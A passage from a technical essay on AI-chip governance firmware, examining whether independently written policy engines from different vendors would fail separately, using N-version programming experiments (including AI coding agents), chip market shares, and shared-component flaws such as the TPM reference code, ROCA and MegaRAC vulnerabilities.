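So far every team has come from the same population and found the same updates hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods. A regulator might, for example, require one vendor to write its engine by hand and another to generate it automatically from a formal description of the rules. Each method has its own difficulty function, t_A or t_B. For any one update the chance that both engines fail is t_A(x) × t_B(x), and the average over all updates is:

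Probability that both fail = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance, which replaces Eckhardt and Lee's variance, is positive if the same updates tend to be difficult for both methods and negative if updates that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance means the engines fail together less often than independent engines would. Even a positive covariance can be an improvement. If difficulty varies equally across updates for both methods, their covariance cannot exceed the variance of either method alone, so mixing two equally reliable methods does no harm and usually helps.

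How much a second method helps depends on how far the two methods' hard updates overlap. Suppose methods A and B both have the failure rates in the example above, but a different 2% of updates are hard for each. Two engines, one written by each method, then fail together on 0.0037% of updates, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent and 0.32% if both were written by the same method. If half of A's hard updates are also hard for B, the engines fail together on 0.16% of updates. The rate matches independence when only 2% of A's hard updates are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance. A regulator hoping for negative covariance would therefore need two methods that share almost no weaknesses, even though both have to interpret the same rules.

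Negative correlation does occur between individual faults. Bishop reports a pair of faults in two reactor protection programs where one program's wrong answers were always 1 and the other's were always 0, so both could never be wrong at once. The equivalent for policy engines would be one engine whose fault causes only false blocks and another whose fault causes only false permits. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, so a regulator could not plan on getting such a pair.

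They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If B produces much less reliable programs than A, a pair made with A and B can fail together more often than two engines both made with A. In a mixed fleet, every chip that runs the worse engine also raises the expected loss. When the methods are equally good but there are fewer methods than engines, the best way to avoid a total failure is to spread the methods evenly. With five engines and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than a 3-1-1 split.

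All these results are averages over the teams that might have written the engines, but the faults in any two finished engines may overlap completely or not at all. The models can help a regulator decide whether to commission several engines and whether to require different methods, but finding out how often the finished engines fail together requires testing them on the same inputs.

### How many engines today's chip market would support

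If every designer put its own engine on its own chips, the market would determine H. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the accelerators sold by the largest designers. It expresses their computing power in H100 equivalents, which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of NVIDIA's H100.

NVIDIA's chips made up 62.5% of the computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Those two shares contribute 0.455 to H. The remaining 12.1% can add at most 0.015, even if it all came from one company, so the effective number of engines was between 2.1 and 2.2. A full breakdown for the last quarter of 2025, in Voronoi's *Ranked*, gives nearly the same result. NVIDIA shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents,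 Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, so H was 0.48 and the five designers were equivalent to 2.1 designers of equal size.

With the correlation from the three-engine example, the effective number for the 2026 shares drops to about 1.6. The standard deviation of the loss (the square root of its variance) would be only about a fifth lower than with a single shared engine.

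The concentration matters even more for the chance of losing most of the world's capacity. If one vendor has more than half, its failure alone is enough to cause such a loss, and the other vendors cannot cause one without it. The probability of losing most of the capacity is therefore the largest vendor's own p, however the vendors' failures are correlated. If NVIDIA's engine were as reliable as a shared engine, giving the other vendors separate engines would not reduce this risk.

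Separate engines would still reduce the damage. With the 2026 shares and the difficulties from the example, a failure of NVIDIA's engine would stop about 75% of capacity on average, made up of NVIDIA's own 62.5% and 32% of everyone else's. A failure of a shared engine would stop all of it.

NVIDIA's share could fall below half. Epoch AI reported on 4 November 2026 that shipments of the processors Google makes with Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters. If every other designer's shipments had stayed flat, NVIDIA's share would have been just under 50%. They probably didn't stay flat, because the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A share just below half would also make little difference. If NVIDIA's engine and almost any other failed together, most of the capacity could still be lost, and in the example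 that would happen on about 0.7% of updates instead of 1%.

Estimation error probably does not change this conclusion either. Epoch AI gives most of its figures a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it is most confident in its NVIDIA figures. If NVIDIA's shipments in late 2025 were lower than estimated by a factor of 1.5 and the estimates for other companies were correct, NVIDIA would still have had 56% of the total.

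A faulty update would stop chips already in use, and quarterly shipments are also only a guide to those. Epoch AI puts NVIDIA at over 60% of their total computing power too. Peak operations may understate the concentration because they leave out memory and the connections between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026, gives shares of the capacity to run AI agents. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips had about half of all peak computing power but 73% of this capacity, and Google's newest processors had 14%. On that measure the effective number of engines is at most 1.8, and it is lower once NVIDIA's older chips are included. These figures are modelled, and in a check with one real AI model, NVIDIA's GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput.

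Adding more small vendors would change little. Splitting the last 12.1% of 2026 shipments among a hundred start-ups instead of one company would raise the effective number of engines by less than 0.1. A large reduction in risk would require the biggest engine to run on fewer chips, either because NVIDIA lost customers to rivals or because its chips ran more than one engine.

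## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail separately

Nobody has measured how often policy engines fail together, but researchers have measured it for other software since the late 1970s. They give several programmers, or more recently several AI models, the same specification and run the programs on the same inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Early experiments found shared faults but were not designed to test independence statistically. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran such a test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using programs written by students in graduate and final-year classes. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks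 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of cases for each program, because using the same set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

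All 27 programs then ran on the same one million random cases. For each case, a program produced 241 results, which were the launch decision and the intermediate values behind it. Knight and Leveson compared these with the results of a 28th program that had already run on several million cases, and they counted any difference or crash as a failure. Because each case represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that a million cases equaled about 20 years of use.

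Individually, the programs did well. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. (Ron and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2026, write that 24 of the original programs failed at least once, but the original results show 21.)

The programs did not fail independently, though. At least two of them failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations (z) above the expected count, and a z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Nine tenths of the coincident failures involved two to four programs, but on two cases eight of the 27 failed at once. A shared education at one university does not explain this, because every common fault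 in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. These shared faults were mostly subtler than the rest, some of which were simple slips. One student, for example, typed the wrong letter in a list of coordinates, and the program passed its acceptance test but then failed on 1,297 of the million cases.

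Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a supplied function that treats two numbers as equal if they agree to a limited precision. A cosine hardly changes near 0 or 180 degrees, so two different angles can have cosines that the function treats as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases.

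More than one student also made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the three are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the other two points are on the same side of that point and 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides. These students forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

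Two programs with the same mistake can therefore fail together almost never or every time. Programs with different mistakes can also fail together. Knight and Leveson later reported coincident failures from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. An auditor who searched two policy engines for matching errors in the code could thus overestimate or underestimate how often they fail together.

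Knight and Leveson do not blame these faults on the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. In most of the nine experiments that Bishop reviews, however, the specification was the main source of shared faults. In one, on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. If policy engines follow this pattern, a certified engine will have few faults, but a large proportion of them could also be in other vendors' engines.

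### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, Michael Lyu, Mark Joseph and John Kelly, criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

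The main objection was that the students had worked too casually. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and his group claimed that its own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included Kelly did test for it, using 20 programs and a process close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

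Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical systems. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were inadequate for such systems, but explained that the 200 cases were only a check for entry into the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. The programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published.

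Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that only identical wrong answers are dangerous, because a voting system can detect that it has no majority when two programs out of three are wrong in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has failed too. The objection would matter little for policy engines in any case, because their only verdicts are "run" and "stop", so two engines that are both wrong on the same input must give the same verdict.

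Avizienis and Lyu considered the task too small to allow much diversity, comparing its six-page specification with the 64-page one for their own flight-control experiment. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs more alike. A regulator would face the same trade-off, since each detail it added to prevent misreadings would leave vendors less room to differ.

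Other limits are harder to dismiss. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson accept that their results apply only to small pieces of a larger system. The part of a policy engine that compares a total with a threshold might be about that size, but licences, clocks and communication between chips would need much more code. Most of the students also had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

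The task may have exaggerated the correlation. Bishop suggests it was close to a worst case because its logic masks many internal errors, much as a threshold masks faults in a licence check. He estimates that this masking alone could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently.

Adding a second and third program still helped. In the 1986 experiment, a vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. The gain is less certain for the NASA programs. The early figures in the reply imply that three programs failed thirty times less often than one, but Bishop cites a later, statistically unbiased estimate of only four times.

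Stricter development helped in a flight-control experiment by Lyu and others, in which the coordinator sent every correction to the specification to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. After the first of two acceptance tests, a vote among three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program. After the second, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Bishop attributes the improvement mainly to better programs with fewer common faults. Diversity worked best where the programs were already good, so a regulator could not use it as a substitute for careful development.

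### Tens of thousands of programs from a contest website

With 27 programs, researchers can show that failures are correlated but learn little about how the correlation changes as programs improve. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used a much larger sample from the UVa Online Judge, a public programming contest. Volunteers around the world, most of them probably university students, submit programs to the contest, which checks them automatically and lets the volunteers try again. The study analysed 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems.

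*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a doctoral thesis based on the same collection, examines pairs of programs that check each other, where an error goes unnoticed only if both programs are wrong. Averaged across the problems, a pair of reliable programs had about a hundredth as many undetected failures as a single program.

Unreliable programs failed almost independently. As the programs improved, their remaining faults became more correlated, so diversity fell further short of the benefit that independent failures would give. This fits the reactor experiment, in which the faults that survived testing were mainly misunderstandings. Vendors therefore could not infer from a low correlation between the failures of early prototypes that their finished engines would fail separately.

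Using different programming languages helped little. Van der Meulen found that Pascal programmers made far fewer mistakes in one kind of loop than C and C++ programmers, but he found no other significant difference in the types of fault. However, the programs were all small, and the programmers could keep resubmitting until the website accepted their answer, which is not how a chip vendor would develop firmware.

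### The same task for AI coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, tools that let a language model write, run and correct code by itself. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and asked each combination to write one version of the program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Among the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

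On a new set of a million random cases, 27 of the 48 successful programs never failed, compared with six of the students' 27. The remaining failures were again correlated, with 429 coincident failures against 115.36 expected.

Programs written in different languages or by different agent systems often failed on the same cases. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same cases in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages and in 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agent systems.

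Most of this came from one geometric shortcut. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle larger than 90 degrees. But if the points lie almost in a line, the circumcircle is much larger than the smallest containing circle, which is only as wide as the distance between the outer points. A program with this fault reports that such points do not fit when they do.

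The published results are consistent with a single group of 18 programs all failing on the same 419 cases, which would account for all but ten of the coincident failures. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs had no failures.

Some of the other failures resemble the students' trouble with cosines. Programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle from the opposite direction to the reference program. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the supplied comparison function it changed the result in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues attribute this failure to an ambiguity in the specification, whose writers had tried to remove all ambiguities forty years earlier.

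Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible sets of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a set. More than two thirds of the sets never failed. But when two of the three programs came from the group of 18, they outvoted the third on all 419 cases.

### What the two experiments would mean for a fleet

Chips in a mixed fleet do not vote, so the counts of coincident failures are more relevant than the voting results. If k of n programs fail on a case, the chance that two programs chosen at random both fail on it is k(k − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. Summing this over the million cases, and doing the same for groups of three, gives the figures below. The last row is the correlation r from the fleet formula.

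| Failures per million cases | 27 student programs (1986) | 48 agent programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 387 |
| Two programs both fail | 13 | 57 |
| Three programs all fail | 1.1 | 20 |
| A vote among three programs fails | 37 | 131 |
| Correlation between two programs | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students' but were much more likely to fail together. When one student's program failed, another failed on the same case 1.8% of the time, compared with 15% for the agents' programs.

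The published totals give the opposite impression, because coincident failures were ten times the expected number in 1986 and less than four times the expected number in 2026. The difference is due largely to one of the agents' programs, which failed 10,469 times. Its failures would often have coincided with those of other programs by chance alone, and they account for about three quarters of the number expected in 2026.

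If three such programs each served as the policy engine on a third of a fleet, a complete outage would be about 640 times rarer than with a single shared engine at the students' level of correlation, and 20 times rarer at the agents'. Both reductions are larger than the eightfold one in the invented example of three engines and a few hard updates. By the fleet formula, the three engines would be equivalent to 2.9 independent ones in the students' case and 2.3 in the agents'. Several engines can therefore keep most of their practical benefit even when the statistical evidence that their failures are correlated is overwhelming.

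The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random cases and reference programs, and because the 2026 result depends almost entirely on the circumcircle. One more sentence in the specification about which circle to use might have prevented nearly all the coincident failures. Without it, 18 of the 48 programs were wrong on the same cases. In a fleet with the same mixture of engines, 37.5% of the chips would have failed together.

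### Twelve models on 224 problems

A result that depends on one mistake in one task is weak evidence about coding models in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, five times per combination. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, two thirds of which were edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

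They first assume that the programs in a group fail independently, and calculate how much more often the group would pass every test for a problem by voting than its members do on their own. Their main measure is the fraction of this improvement that the group actually achieves. A score of 1 means that voting works as well as it would with independent failures, and 0 means that it adds nothing.

| How the programs in a group were chosen | Groups of three | Groups of five |
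|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All by the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| By at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and only about a quarter when one model had written every program. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of language, and the style of prompt hardly mattered. The chance of passing every test rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a group of five.

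Some models complemented each other better than others. Groups of programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.59 with three members and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which passed every test 98% of the time. The best pair of models did so 97% of the time.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same error. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without accounting for how the values were arranged in it. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. This is worrying for firmware because the leap-day and missing-field failures at Azure and CrowdStrike were also edge cases.

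The calculation of what independence would give treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall in these scores reflects ordinary variation in difficulty rather than errors peculiar to language models. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models and the problems that nearly every program solved or failed. Contest problems, however, have precise specifications with one correct answer. The researchers regard this as the best case for independence and expect no more diversity from larger, vaguer tasks.

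### If chip vendors use the same coding models

Suppose several chip vendors each have a coding model write most of a policy engine from a regulator's specification. If they all use the same model, the engines in effect have one author, and a regulator that counted vendors would overestimate the fleet's diversity. The contest results suggest that requiring different models would help, but programs written by models from several companies contained the circumcircle mistake, so this rule could not guarantee that the engines would fail separately. Requiring different programming languages would probably help less.

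Testing may not remove the shared faults either. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suspect that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs. A vendor that used one model to write both the programs and the tests would run a similar risk. If the model wrongly used the circumcircle in a program, its tests would probably accept the wrong answer.

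Now that agents can write programs at little cost, a regulator could have them write dozens of trial engines before it publishes a specification, and see where the engines' outputs differ. In the 2026 experiment, this comparison would have shown the programs splitting 30 to 18 on the same 419 cases and led the regulator to the two conditions that needed clearer wording. Ron and colleagues propose research on using correlated faults in this way to find ambiguities automatically. The method would not reveal a misreading that all the models shared.

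None of these experiments tested firmware. The programs were short, self-contained calculations without signatures, trusted clocks, hardware counters or updates. The agents worked from a brief prompt and no engineer reviewed the result, whereas a vendor would presumably review the code and run far more than 200 tests. The extra review and testing should make each engine more reliable, though van der Meulen's results suggest that the remaining faults would be the more correlated ones.

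The failure rates do not apply to a fleet either. A program that fails on 419 of a million random cases could fail on the first ruleset a regulator issues, or on none for decades, depending on whether real rules include the difficult case. A regulator that issues a few rulesets a year has far too few to estimate a rate.

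## What chips from different vendors still share

The 27 student programs shared little beyond a specification and a supplied function for comparing numbers, yet that function's limited precision contributed to several of their failures. Policy engines from different vendors would share much more, possibly including reference code, a cryptographic library and a root of trust.

The effect on a mixed fleet is easy to calculate. Suppose that on each update the shared parts fail with probability q, which stops every chip. Each of n engines also fails independently with probability a, because of its vendor's own code. Then:

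Probability that all the chips stop = q + (1 − q)aⁿ

Adding engines shrinks aⁿ but does not change q. If three engines each fail on 1% of updates, and a tenth of those failures come from shared parts, all the chips stop on about one update in 1,000. That is ten times rarer than with a single shared engine, but three fully independent engines would all fail on only one update in a million. With the same shared parts, going from three engines to a hundred would leave the rate of one in 1,000 almost unchanged. If half of the failures came from shared parts, a total outage would be only twice as rare as with one engine.

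The table covers eight layers that vendors could share. If the first engine gives a wrong verdict and a second gives the right one, the second engine catches the fault. The fault then affects only part of the fleet, and anyone who compares the two verdicts will notice it.

| Shared layer | What a second engine would catch | What it would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A sentence that the two teams read differently | A gap, or a sentence that both teams misread in the same way |
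| Ruleset | An unusual but valid entry that crashes only one engine | A wrong threshold or a missing licence holder |
| Reference code | A fault in a function that only one team copied | A fault in a function that both teams copied |
| Cryptographic library | A forged signature that only one library accepts, if the engines use different libraries | Any fault in a library that both engines use |
| Root of trust | Almost nothing, because both engines depend on it | A flaw that lets altered firmware start |
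| Compiler | A mistranslation of a pattern that only one team's code contains | A weakness that the compiler adds to everything it builds |
| Conformance tests | One team's mistake on an input that the tests leave out | A wrong expected answer that every vendor has to match |
| Signing and update service | A bad release of one vendor's engine | An outage, or the theft of a key that every chip trusts |

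### Wrong rules and wrong tests

The clearest example of a fault that diversity cannot catch is a mistaken rule that every engine applies correctly. Suppose officials want companies to hold a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, but someone enters 10²⁵. Every engine will require a licence for runs above a tenth of the intended threshold. If the entry is 10²⁷, runs up to ten times the intended threshold will go ahead without a licence on every vendor's chips. An auditor who compares the engines' decisions will find no disagreement and might conclude that the system is working. A similar fault occurred in 2025, when several independently written programs had the same wrong setting on Holesky, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain.

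Protection against such errors has to come from how officials write and approve rulesets. Petrie and Aarne would let a chip accept an update only if enough pre-specified stakeholders had authorised it, which gives several parties a chance to notice a misplaced digit. Petrie and colleagues also include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible baseline rules. If every engine always permitted certain small or harmless uses, an overly strict ruleset could not stop everything, but this would not help with a ruleset that was too lenient.

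Conformance tests can spread mistakes too. Before certifying an engine, a regulator would probably run it on a standard set of inputs and compare its verdicts with the expected ones. If an expected verdict is wrong, an engine that applies the rule correctly will fail the test, and its vendor will have to reproduce the mistake to pass.

Gaps in the tests are harder to see. Vendors that all prepare for the same test will remove the same faults and may leave the same ones behind, such as a leap-day error that no test covers. A regulator could give each vendor different random cases, as Knight and Leveson did with their students. It would then need to take any case that exposed a fault in one engine and rerun it on all the others. Vendors might object that some had received an easier test.

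### Copied code in Trusted Platform Modules

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that holds a computer's secret keys and performs cryptographic operations for the operating system. Some TPMs are separate chips, while others are programs that imitate the chip inside a virtual machine. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, maintains the specification and publishes it with working code that manufacturers can copy into their products.

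*Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* describes two flaws that the security company Quarkslab found in one function of that code in 2022. Because of mistakes about length, the function could read two bytes past the end of a command and write two bytes past the end of the memory that held the command. The code had contained both flaws since at least March 2017.

Every virtualisation product that Quarkslab tested had these flaws, including Microsoft's Hyper-V, VMware Workstation and a library used by both QEMU and VirtualBox. The products compete, but their developers had all used the same function. The effects differed between products. Hyper-V filled unused space with zeros, so the faulty read returned nothing of interest, whereas VMware left data from the previous command there. The danger of the faulty write depended on what each product stored next to the command.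 Two policy engines that copied one faulty function might also fail in different ways or under different conditions.

Quarkslab also expected most makers of TPM chips to be affected, and Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline *TPM 2.0 Library Vulnerabilities May Affect Billions of IoT Devices*. The chip makers' own statements, collected in CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* (2023), point to a much smaller number. Infineon and Microchip reported that code reviews and practical tests had found no problem in their chips, and Nations Technologies reported the same after testing. Intel said its products were unaffected. Nuvoton cleared its current chips but not some discontinued ones, and Quarkslab confirmed the flaw in one Nuvoton chip. The list does not give a reliable count of affected vendors, because many of the companies marked "not affected"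 never sent a statement.

If the manufacturers' statements are right, several chips built to the same specification were unaffected by a fault in the specification's own sample code. Infineon said that its chips answered the faulty read with an error message and that their internal data structure blocked the faulty write. A regulator that published a reference engine to help vendors would therefore need to know how much of it the vendors had copied, which it could not learn by counting brands.

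The repairs took about three to five months. Quarkslab reported the flaws in late November 2022, and the Trusted Computing Group published corrections on 28 February 2023. Microsoft updated Hyper-V in March, and VMware expected to release its fixes in April. Repairing some machines could also involve resetting the TPM to its factory settings.

Keeping the flaws secret in the meantime was difficult. Google added a fix to the public Chromium OS code on 1 December, a week after the first report. The next day, the number of vendors with access to the details rose from 43 to more than 1,600, because manufacturers wanted to alert others in their supply chains. By 5 December, information about the flaws had appeared on the public issue tracker of a Linux distribution based in China.

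Rival states would find this harder still. If their chip makers all used the same reference code, each maker would need early warning of any flaw to repair its chips. But the warning would also show each state how to attack its rivals' chips before they were repaired. Separate code would let a vendor repair a flaw privately, though a state that found the flaw in a rival's engine would have less reason to report it.

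### A certified library that made weak keys

Infineon's chips seem to have escaped the TPM flaws, but in 2017 the shared component at fault was an Infineon library that generated RSA keys on the company's security chips. RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, gives a device a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which must remain secret. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out those primes can calculate the private key.

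In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed that the library chose primes with a particular structure that let an attacker break a key using only the public key, without touching the device. They estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key $40 to $80.

Other manufacturers had built the chips into identity documents, login tokens and laptops. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under two demanding security standards, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. For five years, the certificates gave buyers of many brands the same false assurance.

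Comparing two implementations would probably not have exposed this flaw. In differential testing, engineers feed the same inputs to several implementations and investigate every disagreement. But key generation is random, so even two sound libraries should produce different keys, and signatures made with a weak key still verify correctly. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by studying the statistical properties of many keys from smartcards.

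A different library would still have limited the damage. Keys generated with OpenSSL, a popular open-source library, were unaffected. Keys that the same Infineon chips generated for elliptic-curve cryptography, an alternative to RSA, were also unaffected. A governance system could therefore gain some protection by supporting two types of signature, even if every vendor used the same library.

Nemec and colleagues reported the flaw to Infineon at the beginning of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before making it public. By 16 October, when they announced it, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates or guidance. Fixing the library did not strengthen the keys it had already made, so owners also had to find and replace those. For an accelerator that proves its identity with a key created at the factory, replacing that key would mean convincing a verifier that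 the new one belonged to the same chip. The old key could no longer prove this, because an attacker might have a copy.

### One supplier of management firmware

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. Several server manufacturers buy the firmware for this controller, MegaRAC, from the same company, AMI. According to SecurityWeek, MegaRAC is in millions of devices, including some made by Lenovo, Huawei, Dell and NVIDIA.

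In one proposal for governance firmware, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the management controller with a version that would act as the guarantee processor. They also point out that each accelerator has components from several manufacturers, and that several of those components run their own firmware. Two accelerators with different brands and different policy engines could therefore depend on firmware from the same supplier.

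In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker take over the controller remotely without logging in. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium said it affected more than a dozen manufacturers, according to The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025), but the article lists only three products confirmed to have it. SecurityWeek noted that the flaw resembled one Eclypsium had reported in the same firmware in 2023, and manufacturers that shared the firmware would have received both.

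AMI released its patch on 11 March, but each manufacturer had to build it into its own firmware, and customers had to take servers offline to install it. HPE and Lenovo were among the first to release updates, but Network World reported in late June that manufacturers had been slow to pass on the patch. By then attackers were using the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June and gave federal agencies until 16 July to act, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

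NetApp (2025) shows how long the last stage can take. The storage company listed fixes for one group of its products on 30 July, 141 days after AMI's release and two weeks after the federal deadline. It had moved another group to "Won't Fix" in May.

The update deadline in the flexHEG proposal would only partly solve this problem. It forces a chip to install its vendor's latest release, but that release may not yet contain the supplier's correction. A vendor that took 141 days to include the correction could issue an update every three months and keep its chips running with the flaw. A regulator could instead block every chip that lacked the correction, but customers of slow vendors would then be unable to use their chips until the correction arrived, and any product its vendor had decided not to fix would stop working permanently.

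A flaw in the management controller could stop accelerators even if the policy engine ran elsewhere. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that attackers could force thousands of servers to restart endlessly or damage their hardware with excess voltage. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and it is describing what an attacker could do, not an incident. But if an attacker controlled the power supply, it would not matter who wrote the policy engine.

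### One open root of trust for every vendor

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust backed by several chip companies. Aarne and Petrie name it among the projects that could supply components for a trusted governance design. Vendors that share it could still write separate policy engines.

Aarne and Petrie prefer open-source components partly because most buyers of commercial chips are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are. They think a patient, open process with expert review could probably produce more secure chips. They concede that open-source projects usually have limited resources, but expect that governments and philanthropists could easily provide more. Vendors that shared one block could also split the cost of reviewing it.

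The TPM flaws are a reason for caution about this argument. The reference code was public for more than five years before Quarkslab reported the mistakes, so publication did not lead to a careful enough review. Openness did help Quarkslab, which could examine the published code in detail, whereas the few TPM firmware updates it tried to analyse were encrypted. A regulator that wanted the benefits of a shared open block would have to pay for repeated expert reviews rather than assume volunteers would do them.

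A flaw in a shared root of trust could also be unusually hard to repair. Manufacturers often fix the earliest start-up code permanently in the chip so that attackers cannot change it, but then the manufacturer cannot change it either. If that code accepted altered firmware, an operator could replace any vendor's engine with one that always returned "run". Fixing the flaw might require new chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that an accelerator generation remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so the flawed chips could matter for years.

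Giving each vendor its own root of trust would confine such a flaw to one brand, but an operator who wanted to break the rules could then look for the weakest brand. Putting two on every chip would avoid that weakness at extra cost. Aarne and Petrie describe a design for hostile blocs in which two security processors check each other, and they suggest that raising the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost would not be fatal. Even this design has shared parts, because some mechanism has to compare the two outputs and both blocs have to trust the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several enclosures, each built by a different bloc.

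### Compilers, signing keys and the update service

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Most compiler bugs affect only certain patterns of code, so a bug that affects one engine would often not affect another that was written separately. That might not hold if the same coding model wrote both engines, since they would probably share more patterns.

A deliberately altered compiler is more dangerous, because it could insert the same weakness into every engine it builds. Auditors who read only the source code would find nothing wrong. If several groups built the engine separately but all used the altered compiler, their files would match, so comparing them would not reveal the weakness. At least one group would need to use a compiler with a different origin and compare how the two versions behave instead of comparing the files, because different compilers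 produce different instructions from the same source.

The update service is the last layer that every chip might share. With flexHEG's update deadline, the danger of an outage depends on how often the service publishes updates. If the deadline is 90 days and updates come out every 90 days, a one-day delay stops the fleet. If they come out every 30 days and the chips install them promptly, the service can miss a release and stay down for another 60 days before any chip stops. Frequent releases protect against an outage better than a second engine would, although each release could also introduce a new fault.

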